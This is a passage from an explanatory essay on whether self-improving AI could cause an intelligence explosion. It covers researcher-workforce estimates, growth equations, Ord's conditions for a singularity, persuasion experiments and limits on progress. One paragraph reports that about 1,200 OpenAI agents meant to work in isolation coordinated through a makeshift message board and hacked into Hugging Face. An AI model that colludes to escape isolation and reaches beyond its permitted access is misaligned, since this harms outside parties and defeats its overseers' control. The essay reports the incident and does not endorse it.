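Chan and colleagues estimate how large a workforce this would allow. They start from OpenAI's computers, which can generate on the order of 10¹³ tokens a day. On a set of AI research tasks, models produced an average of 5 × 10⁵ tokens in runs of up to eight hours, which they treat as one researcher's working day. The division gives

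10¹³ ÷ (5 × 10⁵) = 2 × 10⁷,

or about 20 million researchers. A researcher-day might take ten times more or fewer tokens than that, so they give a range of 2 million to 200 million. The leading companies currently employ thousands.

The estimate assumes that an AI as good as an expert researcher would cost about as much to run as today's models, and that OpenAI would use all its capacity for research, leaving none for customers. Its figure of 5 × 10⁵ tokens per working day may also be far too low for agents on long projects. In May 2026 Google claimed that a team of its agents had built an operating system with 2.6 billion tokens, at a cost of $917. Kapoor, Narayanan and three colleagues examined the claim in the newsletter *AI as Normal Technology* and noted that simple operating systems are a common undergraduate project. At the estimate's rate, 2.6 billion tokens would be 5,200 days of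 work, or about 20 years, far longer than a student project takes. The comparison isn't exact, because Google's total probably includes text that the agents read as well as text they wrote. But even if a researcher-day took fifty times as many tokens as Chan and colleagues assume, OpenAI could run the equivalent of 400,000 researchers.

Twenty million copies wouldn't necessarily achieve twenty million times as much as one, partly because they would tend to make the same mistakes. Chan and colleagues also note that a huge number of mediocre researchers might not be able to replace one genius. A collective superintelligence needs members who are good enough at the work, and the calculation assumes that the copies are.

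### From the average person to Einstein

Yudkowsky has long argued that we overestimate the distance between human minds because we mostly compare people with other people. On a scale of intelligence that includes mice and chimpanzees, the village idiot and Einstein are almost at the same point.

*Superintelligence FAQ*, a 2016 introduction loosely adapted from Bostrom's book, illustrates this with invented scores. On the first scale, a chimpanzee scores 30, the village idiot 60, the average person 100 and Einstein 200. A machine that gained two points a year would take 70 years to get from the village idiot to Einstein, which would give people plenty of time to prepare. On the second scale, the chimpanzee scores 60, the village idiot 90, the average person 98 and Einstein 100, so the same machine would take five years.

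The case for the second scale comes from evolution. According to the FAQ, the step from the first rat-like creatures to chimpanzees took about 50 million years and major changes to the brain. The step from chimpanzees to people took about five million years and much smaller changes, and the difference between an average person and Einstein is ordinary variation. The argument assumes that what was quick for evolution will be easy for engineers. The history of computing gives this some support, since computers could do arithmetic and play chess, which evolution had almost no time to work on, decades before they could reliably recognise a cat.

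Yet machines don't always cross the human range quickly. By 1967, an MIT chess program called Mac Hack was playing in human tournaments at about the level of a weak club player, but a computer didn't beat the world champion until thirty years later. Go programs improved slowly at first and then quickly. In 1997, the best program could beat an 11-year-old only with a large head start. As late as September 2015, no program had beaten a professional without a head start, but six months later AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, who had won 18 world titles, by four games to one. Yudkowsky's point is mostly about how suddenly superintelligence would arrive. If the human range is wide, a machine that keeps improving will still reach the top of it, but later.

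### Where machines have passed the experts

Chess also shows how much room there can be above the best human player. Magnus Carlsen's rating peaked at 2882, the highest any person has reached, and the best programs are rated at around 3600. The rating system predicts that a player rated *d* points lower will average 1 / (1 + 10^(*d*/400)) points per game, which for a 700-point difference is about 0.017, or fewer than two points in a hundred games. The comparison is rough because the programs earn their ratings against each other. Noughts and crosses has no such room, because a child can learn to play it perfectly and even a superintelligence could then do no better than draw.

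Board games have fixed rules and a clear winner, so it isn't obvious how far results in them apply to other work. Mathematics is closer to research, and computers can check many of its answers. In July 2025, experimental systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad. That was enough for a gold medal, though a couple of dozen teenage contestants scored higher. Those systems are already out of date. Chan and colleagues list mathematics among the fields where AI could become superhuman long before it does in general.

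Persuasion is a harder test in some ways, because it has no fixed rules and the judges are people. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) asked people in Britain to rate their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100. Each person then had a text conversation with an AI or a human who tried to persuade them, and rated the policy again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and could win cash prizes. Compared with a chat about something unrelated to politics, the debaters raised agreement by 8.3 points. The AI raised it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

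The researchers then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. They were still 4.1 points behind the AI. None of the 318 estimates for individual persuaders was higher than the AI's average.

The AI seems to have won mainly by writing more. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The total number of claims was a better predictor of how persuasive a conversation was than the number of accurate claims. In Bostrom's terms, this looks more like an advantage in speed than in quality, though a human opponent still can't copy it.

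Hackenburg and colleagues also tested whether people would donate money. Participants who talked to the AI gave Save the Children about 21 pence more of a £1 bonus than a control group did, while those who talked to a professional fundraiser gave about 7 pence more. But five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and after about four and a half months the researchers could no longer detect any effect on donations. The participants were also paid volunteers who chatted with strangers by text, and the experts might do better face to face or among friends.

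### Is intelligence one thing?

The writer Kevin Kelly argues in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017) that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" has no clear meaning. He therefore rejects the idea, which this section has relied on so far, that a machine can have more or less intelligence. A squirrel can remember where it has hidden thousands of nuts, which most people couldn't do, but nobody concludes that squirrels are smarter than people or calculates an overall score.

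Kelly is right that a single scale from mouse to Einstein is a simplification, and this weakens any argument that relies on distances along it. But we can sometimes compare two minds without a single scale. A mind that is better than another at every task that matters is better overall, no matter how we weigh the tasks. Bostrom makes this kind of comparison when he defines superintelligence as far better than people in *virtually all* domains of interest.

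The objection is stronger as a point about timing. A system meets Bostrom's definition only when it has surpassed people in nearly every field, including those where it is weakest. Suppose ten abilities matter, and each independently has a 90% chance of being superhuman by a certain year. The chance that all ten are superhuman by then is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. The true figure would be higher, because abilities that depend on the same underlying methods tend to improve together. Still, it may take many years to get from the first superhuman ability to the last. Progress seems likely to be uneven, since today's models have mastered unfamiliar games but score zero on a test of legal work.

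Chollet raised a different problem in his essay *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017). He argued that a person's intelligence depends on the brain, the body, the surroundings and above all the culture, which supplies language, tools and thousands of years of other people's solutions. In his view, a brilliant child who grew up alone in a jungle would invent very little, and surroundings would limit a single machine with a better brain in the same way.

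This is a good argument against a lone genius in a box, but AI companies aren't building one. Their models learn from much of what people have written, and they can use the internet, run software and work with copies of themselves. They can also organise themselves, sometimes when nobody wants them to. According to Chan and colleagues, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation coordinated through a makeshift message board in the summer of 2026 and hacked into the AI company Hugging Face.

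The idea that intelligence is social can even support the expectation of superintelligence. In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, published in Science, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) claim that the intelligence explosion is "already here". They see it in the "society of thought" inside each reasoning model (a model that works through a problem in writing before it answers), in people who work together with AI, and in groups of agents beginning to collaborate at scale. They use "intelligence explosion" more loosely than Chan and colleagues. Evans and his co-authors take it for granted that machine intelligence will become radically more powerful, and they see the open question as whether people will build suitable institutions around it.

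### Problems that no intellect can solve

Some problems can't be solved by any amount of intelligence. If a spy encrypts a message with a random key as long as the message and never reuses the key, every possible message of that length fits the encrypted text equally well. No intellect could work out which one the spy sent, because the text doesn't contain that information. So Yudkowsky can't be literally right that no problem is hard in itself and that a mind with enough intelligence would find every one obvious, as he wrote in a passage Urban quotes in Wait But Why.

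In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict that AI will far outperform people at relatively few real-world tasks that depend on thinking. They argue that people are already close to the limit at many others, because most of the remaining error comes from chance. For example, they predict that AI won't do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, especially if the people work in teams with simple software, or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

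Some arithmetic shows what they mean by "irreducible error". A common way to score a forecast is to take the difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't) and square it, so that lower scores are better. If the true probability is *p* and the forecast is *f*, the average score is

*p*(1 − *p*) + (*f* − *p*)².

The first part is the irreducible error. If an event has a 70% chance of happening, a perfect forecaster says 0.7 and has an average squared error of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Someone who says 0.6 averages 0.22, so even a superintelligence could do only 0.01 better.

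The weak point is that the true probability depends on what the forecaster knows. Suppose that better information divides these 70% events into two equal groups, with chances of 95% and 45%. The best possible average then falls from 0.21 to about 0.15. Weather forecasters have made gains of this kind for decades, adding about a day of useful range every ten years. But chaos makes each further gain harder. If errors in a forecast doubled every two days, measuring the atmosphere a thousand times more precisely would add only about 20 days of range, because a thousand is roughly ten doublings. Nobody knows how close human forecasters are to the limit for elections or wars, so Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction could be right but needs testing. A superintelligence also wouldn't have to predict everything to be powerful, just as an engineer can build a bridge that survives a storm without knowing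 when the storm will come.

The results from Hackenburg and colleagues count partly against the Knight First Amendment Institute essay. The essay says that human slowness doesn't matter in most areas, but it seems to have accounted for most of the gap between the AI and the debaters in these conversations. The results don't contradict the essay's prediction, which is about persuading people to act against their own interests. The essay explicitly excludes experiments in which people give a small bonus to charity, since they often do that willingly.

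Narayanan and Kapoor argue more broadly for comparing power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment, rather than intelligence. Our brains hardly differ from those of our distant ancestors, but technology has made us so much more powerful that we would look superintelligent to them. In their view, AI is more of this technology, so it should be compared with people *who use AI*, and they see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than those people.

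That comparison works only as long as people contribute something. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that in chess they no longer do, since a player who teams up with a program can hardly do better than accept its moves. If the same happens in more fields, people with AI will be no more capable than AI alone, and the remaining argument will be about control, namely that people should stay in charge. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI's capabilities are likely to keep increasing indefinitely, so on the narrower question of whether there is room above the human level, they are closer to Bostrom than their title suggests.

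They argue separately that AI's effects will be gradual, because companies and institutions take decades to absorb a new technology. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to the essay, objects that they are too quick to infer from gradual effects that AI resembles earlier technologies, since the effects may be gradual only at first.

In their newsletter, Kapoor and Narayanan have kept the thesis but qualified parts of it. On 21 May 2026 they stressed that slow adoption protects jobs better than it protects against misuse, because an attacker doesn't have to wait for an organisation to change how it works. The next day, in the post about Google's operating system, they criticised the company for withholding the prompt, the code and the records of the run. But they wrote that the experiment adds to "mounting evidence" that agents can work on certain kinds of tasks for very long periods with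 little or no human help and without getting stuck.

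## How AI that improves AI could speed up its own progress

Superintelligence could arrive gradually without help from AI, but a sudden arrival depends on a feedback loop. Suppose a company's AI systems can do its researchers' jobs, and one finds a way to run the company's best model with half the computing power. The company can then run twice as many copies on the same chips, and all of them can look for the next improvement. If that improvement makes the model better at research as well as more efficient, the following round starts with more copies, each more skilled.

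Many technologies help to improve themselves, but AI could differ in how much of the work it takes over, according to Chan and colleagues. Engineers have long designed computer chips with software that runs on earlier chips. That software helps with only part of the job, and it has not led to runaway progress. As an AI system replaces researchers on more tasks, it speeds up more of the process that will produce its successor.

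The loop can also run faster in software than in hardware. A company can use a better algorithm almost as soon as someone finds it, but a better chip requires a factory that takes years to build. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate that the price of running a language model at a given level of ability falls by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the task. At those rates, a fixed budget would pay for a hundred times as many automated researchers after eight months to a little over two years, whereas the number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much. Part of the fall in price comes from cheaper hardware, so better software alone would take longer.

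### Doublings that get shorter

The simplest calculation of where such a loop could lead is the speed explosion, in which the doublings of computing speed take two years, one year, six months and so on. In general, if the first doubling takes a time *T* and each later one takes a fraction *q* as long as the one before, all of them together take

*T* / (1 − *q*),

which here is 2 / (1 − ½) = 4. If *q* is 1, every doubling takes equally long and the series never ends. That is ordinary exponential growth.

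These tidy numbers come from later retellings. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, had a more careful version that includes money. The cost of computing was then halving about every four years, and he assumed that the speed of this progress was proportional to the size of the computer science community, counting people and machines together. Once the machines were worth as many computer scientists as the people, costs would halve every two years. Let *c* be the size of the community (with the human one as 1) and *x* the computing power that a dollar buys. His equations are

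*dc/dt* = *Rx* and *d*(ln *x*)/*dt* = 0.173*c*.

The first equation means that the community grows by whatever the yearly budget *R* will buy, and the number 0.173 makes the cost halve every four years when *c* is 1. If *R* is 1, a year's spending at the starting price buys machines equivalent to the whole human community, and *c* becomes infinite after about four and a half years. With a tenth of the money it takes eleven years, and with a hundredth about twenty-one and a half. The 99% cut delays the explosion by only 17 years because most of the growth comes from falling prices.

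Solomonoff didn't believe in the infinity. He pointed out that an infinity in science usually means the equations have stopped being valid. He suspected the assumption that computing would keep getting cheaper, since this had so far required a series of radically new inventions such as the transistor and the integrated circuit. He still thought it very likely that the community could grow at least a hundredfold within the eleven years. To convey what that would be like, he asked readers to imagine relativity, aeroplanes, quantum mechanics, lasers and the rest of a century's discoveries all arriving in a single year.

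The main problem with both versions is that they describe hardware loops. In the tidy version, the fourth doubling takes three months, which is too short to design a new generation of chips, build the factory and replace the old machines. Recent work concentrates on software because improving it doesn't require building factories.

### The proportionality thesis

Solomonoff's machines become cheaper and more numerous. A loop that makes machines more *intelligent* needs something like Chalmers's proportionality thesis, which holds that gains in intelligence bring proportionate gains in the ability to design intelligent machines.

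The argument depends heavily on the gains being "proportionate". If every system can design one that is 10% more intelligent than itself, the 49th generation is over a hundred times as intelligent as the first designer. But Chalmers notes that the gains could shrink. If a 10% gain allows only a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on, the total gain never exceeds about 21%. Chalmers's argument requires the thesis to hold only until the series reaches superintelligence, which might take a hundred generations or fewer.

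He defends the thesis by arguing that small differences in design ability already seem to have large effects among people. Turing designed a computer, whereas an average person in his place would have designed nothing important. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of Thorstad's paper criticises this support as brief. The example is also a little beside the point, because it compares two designers who face the same problem, whereas in the loop the problem changes. A machine twice as clever as Turing has to improve on a machine as clever as itself, and the added difficulty could outweigh its advantage over him.

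The mathematician John von Neumann had a similar threshold in mind in the late 1940s, while working on machines that build other machines. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) quotes his idea of a "critical size". Below it, each machine can build only something simpler than itself, and above it the process can become explosive. Von Neumann never managed to define the complexity he wanted to measure.

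### The growth equation

Most recent studies use an equation in which the growing difficulty of the problem has a term of its own. The economist Charles Jones introduced it in 1995 to describe technological progress in general. Applied to AI, it is

*dA/dt* = *A*^(1 − β) × *E*^λ,

where *A* is the quality of the software, *dA/dt* is the speed at which it improves, and *E* is the amount of research labour. One way to measure *A* is by how little computing it takes to train a model to a fixed standard. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, put the improvement at a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, taking the language model GPT-2 as the standard.

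The exponent λ measures how much extra researchers help. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress. If λ is ½, doubling them makes progress only about 1.4 times as fast, because they duplicate each other's work or wait for each other. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, a team of fixed size adds the same amount to *A* every year, which is a shrinking percentage of *A*. If β is greater than 1, the yearly amount shrinks too.

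While people do the research, the only way to keep up the percentage growth is to keep hiring. Full automation changes this because *E* now depends on *A*. When the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many automated researchers, so *E* = *kA* for some constant *k*. Putting this into the equation gives

*dA/dt* = *A*^(1 − β) × (*kA*)^λ = *k*^λ × *A*^(1 + λ − β).

Dividing both sides by *A* gives the percentage growth rate, which is proportional to *A*^(λ − β). So the outcome depends on whether λ is bigger than β, or equivalently, whether *r* = λ/β is bigger than 1. Chan and colleagues call *r* the returns to research effort.

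- If *r* is below 1, the growth rate falls as the software gets better. Progress continues but fades.
- If *r* is exactly 1, the extra researchers make up for the harder problems, and growth is exponential.
- If *r* is above 1, the growth rate rises with every improvement, and each doubling of *A* takes less time than the last.

*r* is also the number of times the automated workforce doubles when the total research done so far doubles. If *r* is above 1, each doubling of research more than doubles the workforce, so the next doubling takes less time. Physical limits must eventually push *r* below 1, since no software can become infinitely efficient, but nobody knows how much progress is possible before then.

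Under this equation, the explosion that Good predicted isn't guaranteed. Even if machines did all of the research, and did it faster than people ever did, the problems could get harder faster than the number of machines grew.

Cunningham and colleagues give a more general rule that shows where a loop can fail. An *elasticity* is the percentage by which one thing changes when another rises by 1%. They calculate a loop's strength by multiplying the elasticities of its links, then add the strengths of the loops together. Progress accelerates by itself when the total is above 1. In the equation above, better software affects the discovery of further ideas directly, with an elasticity of 1 − β. It also enlarges the workforce (elasticity 1), which speeds up discovery (elasticity λ). The total is 1 − β + λ, which is above 1 exactly when λ is above β.

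Because the links multiply, one poor link weakens the whole loop. If a 1% gain in efficiency made the AI workforce only 0.5% more productive, the total would be 1 − β + ½λ, and progress would accelerate only if λ were more than twice β.

### Seventeen months to a tenfold speed-up

Chan and colleagues fill in the equation by averaging the central estimates from three subfields of AI research, which gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so *r* is about 1.39. The difference λ − β is 0.39, so each doubling of *A* multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31. Each doubling therefore takes about 76% as long as the one before. They set the first doubling at 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how long better software currently takes to double the efficiency of training.

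| Doubling | How long it takes (months) | Months since the start | Software quality (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 4.5 | 4.5 | 2 |
| 3rd | 2.6 | 10.5 | 8 |
| 5th | 1.5 | 14.0 | 32 |
| 7th | 0.9 | 16.0 | 128 |
| 9th | 0.5 | 17.2 | 512 |

For the growth rate to rise tenfold, *A* has to double about 8.5 times. Chan and colleagues round this up to nine, and the nine doublings take

4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months.

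By then, progress that takes a year at today's pace would take about five weeks. Without acceleration, nine doublings would take 40 months, so the feedback loop would produce the same software almost two years sooner.

The result is sensitive to the inputs. If the first doubling takes twice as long, so does the whole process. The GPT-2 figure from Cunningham and colleagues implies one doubling every nine months, which would stretch the 17 months to about 34.

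The value of λ, 1.40, is also surprising because it means that doubling the number of researchers multiplies the speed of progress by about 2.6, as if they helped each other more than they got in each other's way. Many versions of the equation, including the one Tadepalli uses, cap λ at 1. If λ were 1 and β stayed at 1.01, *r* would be 0.99 and progress would very slowly fade. This doesn't refute the calculation, because a new estimate with λ held at 1 would probably change β too. Solomonoff gave a reason to expect something like a high λ for machines. The parts of one large machine could share everything they know in full detail, while human scientists have to put their ideas into words.

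The calculation starts at today's pace, which tends to underestimate how fast progress would be. If automation suddenly gave a company millions of researchers instead of thousands, progress would probably jump before the first doubling finished. But the calculation also leaves out any shortage of computing power or data and assumes that *r* stays the same throughout, and these simplifications tend to make its estimate too fast.

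It also can't be right for long, because by the formula for Solomonoff's series, all the doublings together take 4.5 / (1 − 0.76) = 18.75 months. The software would therefore become infinitely good less than two months after progress had become ten times as fast. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that this is impossible, since researchers have to solve some problems one after another and hardware can only run so fast.

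### Why the curve may never go vertical

Mathematicians call a point where a curve shoots up to infinity at a definite date a vertical asymptote, or a singularity. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows that the singularities in these models come partly from the choice of equation. If *dA/dt* is proportional to *A* raised to any fixed power above 1, growth always ends in a singularity. (Ord uses the letter *r* for that whole power, which here is 1 + λ − β. With the numbers from Chan and colleagues both come to about 1.39, but only because β happens to be close to 1.)

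Growth can be faster than any exponential and still never reach a singularity. Ord's example is

*dA/dt* = *A* log *A*.

Let *B* be the natural logarithm of *A*. *B* changes at the rate (*dA/dt*)/*A*, which equals log *A*, which is *B*. So *B* grows exponentially, and *A* grows as the exponential of an exponential. The percentage growth rate of *A* rises without limit, but *A* is finite at every date.

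An equation like this might hold if *A* were the number of AI researchers and each researcher's contribution grew with the logarithm of their number, perhaps because they learned a little from each other's work. Kurzweil also preferred this form because he found it hard to explain how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge.

These cases are rare among smooth equations, but they become the normal case once the model accounts for improvements arriving in steps. Somebody has to design, train and test a new system before it can help with the next one, whereas a differential equation assumes that every gain feeds back into research instantly. Ord calls the time one cycle takes the *generation time*.

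If *dA/dt* = *A*² and *A* starts at 1, *A* goes to infinity at time 1. If *A* instead increases by *A*² once per unit of time, it is only 2 at time 1, then 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. This growth is very fast, but *A* stays finite because a finite number of finite steps cannot add up to infinity.

For the curve to go vertical, then, the steps themselves have to get shorter. Ord's theorem states exactly how much shorter. Let *T*ₙ be the time that the *n*th trip round the loop takes, and let Δ*A*ₙ be the gain it brings. There is a singularity if and only if both of these are true:

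- the times *T*₁ + *T*₂ + *T*₃ + … add up to a finite total;
- the gains Δ*A*₁ + Δ*A*₂ + Δ*A*₃ + … add up to infinity.

If the trip times add up to infinity, the system can complete only finitely many trips before any given date. Each trip adds a finite amount to *A*, so *A* is still finite on that date. If the gains add up to a finite total, *A* can never rise by more than that total, however many trips there are. But if the times add up to a finite total and the gains add up to infinity, the system completes infinitely many trips by a finite date, and *A* passes every level before then.

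The tidy version of Solomonoff's series passes the test, because 2 + 1 + ½ + … adds up to 4. Generation times of 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on fail it, although they shrink towards zero. Their total grows without limit, because ⅓ + ¼ is more than ½, and so is the sum of the next four terms, then the next eight, and so on. Bigger gains can't make up for this, and there would be no singularity even if every trip multiplied *A* by 2 to the power of *A*. If the times shrink slightly faster, as 1/*n*^1.01, then gains of just 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on are enough to produce a singularity.

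The time *A* takes to double is a poor guide to how long each pass through the loop takes, because it also depends on how much *A* grows per pass. A loop that takes one second and doubles *A* has the same doubling time as a loop that takes two seconds and quadruples it. In the table above, the ninth doubling takes about two weeks, while training a leading model can take three months or more. Both figures can be true if one generation brings several doublings. But for *A* to keep following the equation as it rises, training would have to take weeks, then days, then minutes.

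Ord thinks generation times are very unlikely to get arbitrarily close to zero. Developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing technology takes decades, and designing a better way to train a model from scratch takes months. Rewriting the software that connects a model to its tools can take seconds, but that software is a small part of what makes an AI system good at research. If the model stays the same, such quick loops soon run out of improvements. Zhang and colleagues report that most loops in which today's language models improve themselves do level off quickly. In one well-known method, the model criticises and rewrites its own answers, and the gains stop after a few rounds.

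If generation times have a minimum, Ord expects an intelligence explosion to go through several phases. Progress starts out exponential, at the pace of human researchers. As AI takes over the research, the generation time falls and the growth rate climbs. Once the generation time reaches its minimum, growth becomes exponential again, now at a machine's pace, provided each generation still brings the same percentage gain. Finally, progress levels off as the systems approach whatever limit they face.

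It would be hard to tell which kind of growth was under way while it was happening. Suppose some measure of ability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. That is faster than exponential, and if the pattern continued, ability would be about 310 times higher after a year, but it would never reach a singularity. Whether growth reaches a singularity depends on its whole future course, so a measurement of *r* over a limited period is evidence about an explosion but can't confirm it or rule it out.

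### More researchers or better ones

The equation treats *A* as a single number, but software can improve in two ways with different effects. One is to reduce the computing power needed to run an AI system, which gives a company more automated researchers of the same ability. In this case, *E* = *kA* is easy to justify. The other is to reduce the computing power needed to *train* a system, which lets a company build a more capable one with the chips it has. To keep *E* = *kA* in that case, one must assume that the effective number of researchers rises in proportion to the gain, which Chan and colleagues admit is questionable.

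When *A* measures only the cost of running a model, the result is what Ord calls a labour explosion rather than an intelligence explosion. A company could end up with a billion copies of a competent researcher but no one who could do anything that researcher can't. Ord regards models that define *A* this way as something of a lower bound, because AI systems could always spend some of their effort on making their successors smarter, and would presumably do so when that was the better use of it.

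Tadepalli uses the example of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models, to show why the number of researchers isn't all that matters. If all research labour were interchangeable, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Radford. Tadepalli finds this implausible, so his model separates *capability*, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from *efficiency*, how much work it gets out of each chip on those tasks. Each has its own version of *r*, and both have to be above 1 for progress to keep accelerating.

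If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people eventually limit progress. With his numbers, if AI could do half the tasks, unlimited computing power would raise research output only about sixfold. If only capability improves, the company has to spread the same chips over more and more tasks. A very high return on one kind of improvement can't make up for a poor return on the other, and a single *r* would not show this.

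Measuring intelligence is a further difficulty because, as Chalmers noted, an argument that works on one scale of intelligence will fail on another, such as a logarithmic one. Progress in chess programs, for example, has been roughly linear in rating points but exponential in the odds of winning, because a fixed gain in rating multiplies the odds by a fixed factor. Singularities are less affected by the choice of scale, because if a quantity passes every limit by some date, so does its logarithm.

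Even a true singularity might not matter much. Engineers often measure reliability by the average time between failures. If an AI system stopped making mistakes on a certain kind of task, that average would become infinite, but the system would only have reached 100% accuracy on those tasks. Ord warns that something similar applies to the time horizon, a popular measure of AI progress published by the research organisation METR. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long skilled humans take to do it, that an AI system can complete at a stated success rate. It could in theory become infinite while the system still learned more slowly than a person or lacked creativity.

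An explosion in one ability leads to superintelligence only if other abilities improve too. Cunningham and colleagues consider the possibility that AI rapidly improves at the narrow task of optimising AI, while the broad abilities that matter to the rest of the economy improve much more slowly. Chalmers partly answered this in 2010. A system that is superb at designing AI doesn't have to be good at chemistry or diplomacy itself, as long as it can design another system that is. That seems likely where the designer can test its designs quickly, and less likely where it must wait years to learn whether they work.

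### Reaching superintelligence without a singularity

Superintelligence is a finite distance above the human level, however large, so fast growth can cover that distance without reaching a singularity, where the rate of progress would become infinite. Even growth that doesn't accelerate might be enough. Ord points out that if automation made progress ten times as fast and the pace then stayed constant, each year would bring a decade's worth of advances at the old pace.

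A loop with *r* below 1 could also improve software a great deal before it faded. Suppose, with invented numbers, that λ is 0.8 and β is 1, so that *r* is 0.8. Automation then gives a company 18 times as much research labour, a modest increase compared with the millions of automated researchers that Chan and colleagues expect. Progress becomes about ten times as fast (18^0.8). Each doubling of *A* then takes 15% longer than the one before. By the time progress has slowed to today's pace, the software is 100,000 times better than at the start. If the loop can run that fast, this takes a little over two years, compared with more than six at today's pace. Nobody knows whether software 100,000 times better would be superintelligent, because the equations don't include the number of doublings between a human-level system and a superintelligence.

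## What could weaken or stop the feedback loop

Millions of automated researchers would still need good ideas, chips to test them on, and time for the tests to finish. If any of these ran short, the loop could slow or stall. Chan and colleagues think an intelligence explosion could overcome these limits, but they describe the evidence as mixed and sometimes indirect.

### Ideas get harder to find

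In most fields, researchers make the easy discoveries first. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks, where the fish that remain are warier and in deeper water. In the 1950s, American regulators approved more than forty drugs for every billion dollars (adjusted for inflation) spent on drug research, but by the 2000s that had fallen to fewer than one.

The best-known study of this pattern is *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economist Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues. One of their examples is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. Chipmakers kept up that pace from 1971 to 2014, but by 2014 they needed eighteen times as much research as in 1971. Thorstad expects self-improving AI to face the same difficulty, because it comes from the problem itself and remains when machines take over the research.

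Even so, a loop can accelerate while ideas get harder to find. The returns to research effort, *r*, is the number of times output doubles for each doubling of research. Over those 43 years, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times while the research behind it doubled about four times, so *r* was about 5. That is far above the threshold of 1 for acceleration, even though chips are a standard example of declining research productivity. (*r* would be lower for labour alone, because Bloom and his colleagues counted spending, which also pays for equipment.) For the American economy as a whole, the *r* calculated from their numbers is only about a third. Since *r* differs so much between fields, researchers have to measure it for AI.

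### Thorstad's demand for evidence

Thorstad also argues that a long period of accelerating growth in intelligence is an extraordinary claim that needs extraordinary evidence. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level after 17.9 months, and becomes infinite at 18 months. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a similar curve to world population growth, and it wrongly predicted that the population would become infinite in 2026. The population is now a little over 8 billion, and the United Nations projection that Thorstad cites levels off at around 11 billion by 2100.

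This is a fair demand to make of the claim Thorstad attacks, that machines will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. The argument by Chan and colleagues requires much less. In their calculation, software has to become about 360 times better for progress to become ten times as fast. Cunningham and his colleagues estimate that software improved by more than that between 2019 and 2026, so only the speed of the improvement would be new.

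Thorstad also argues that intelligence grows far more slowly than the computing power behind it. He cites a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling, which found that exponential increases in computing power brought at best linear gains in performance. The number of transistors on the best chips grew about 33 million times between 1972 and 2022, from 3,500 to 114 billion, but few people would say that computers became that much more intelligent.

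Thorstad invited his opponents to name a measure of ability that grows exponentially. METR's time horizon, first published in 2025, is a candidate, and Tadepalli cites a doubling time of 131 days since 2023. Companies were also using much more computing power and better algorithms each year. On the estimates Tadepalli uses, ten times as much computing, counting better algorithms as extra computing, lengthens the time horizon roughly fivefold. So the gain is less than proportional, as Thorstad says, but ability by this measure still grows exponentially when computing does. It is less clear that a system that can do tasks twice as long is twice as intelligent.

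Thorstad is more convincing when he criticizes Chalmers's support for the proportionality thesis, which is a comparison between Turing and an average person. The comparison describes a single moment at the beginning of computing, before anyone had used up the easy ideas, so it is little evidence about the hundredth generation of self-improving machines. It also equates a talent for designing computers with intelligence. Some of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but unable to design a computer.

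### Measuring the returns to AI research

Chan and colleagues take their estimates of *r* from Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025). Ho and Whitfill measured the research going into a field by counting its published papers, and measured the results using existing estimates of how quickly better algorithms reduce the computing needed for a given result. They then worked out which values of *r* would fit both.

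Their central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9. The 90% interval is 1.07 to 3.21 for language models, 0.73 to 2.09 for computer vision, and 0.38 to 2.71 for reinforcement learning, in which programs learn by trial and error. Only the interval for language models lies entirely above 1. Tadepalli also lists an earlier central estimate of 0.83 for computer chess. Ho and Whitfill point out that chess has much better data, because ratings record how strong the programs were at each date, while the other fields offer only an average rate of improvement. The field with the best data has the lowest *r*, which is a little worrying, though chess programs may not be typical of AI.

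Counting language papers leaves out a lot of relevant research, such as the computer vision work that inspired the "residual connections" in today's language models. Academic research has probably grown more slowly than research at AI companies, so if Ho and Whitfill could include all the outside work that contributes to language models, they would probably find that total research had grown more slowly and that *r* was higher. They also admit that some of their separate values for λ and β are unrealistic, but hope that the ratio is more reliable.

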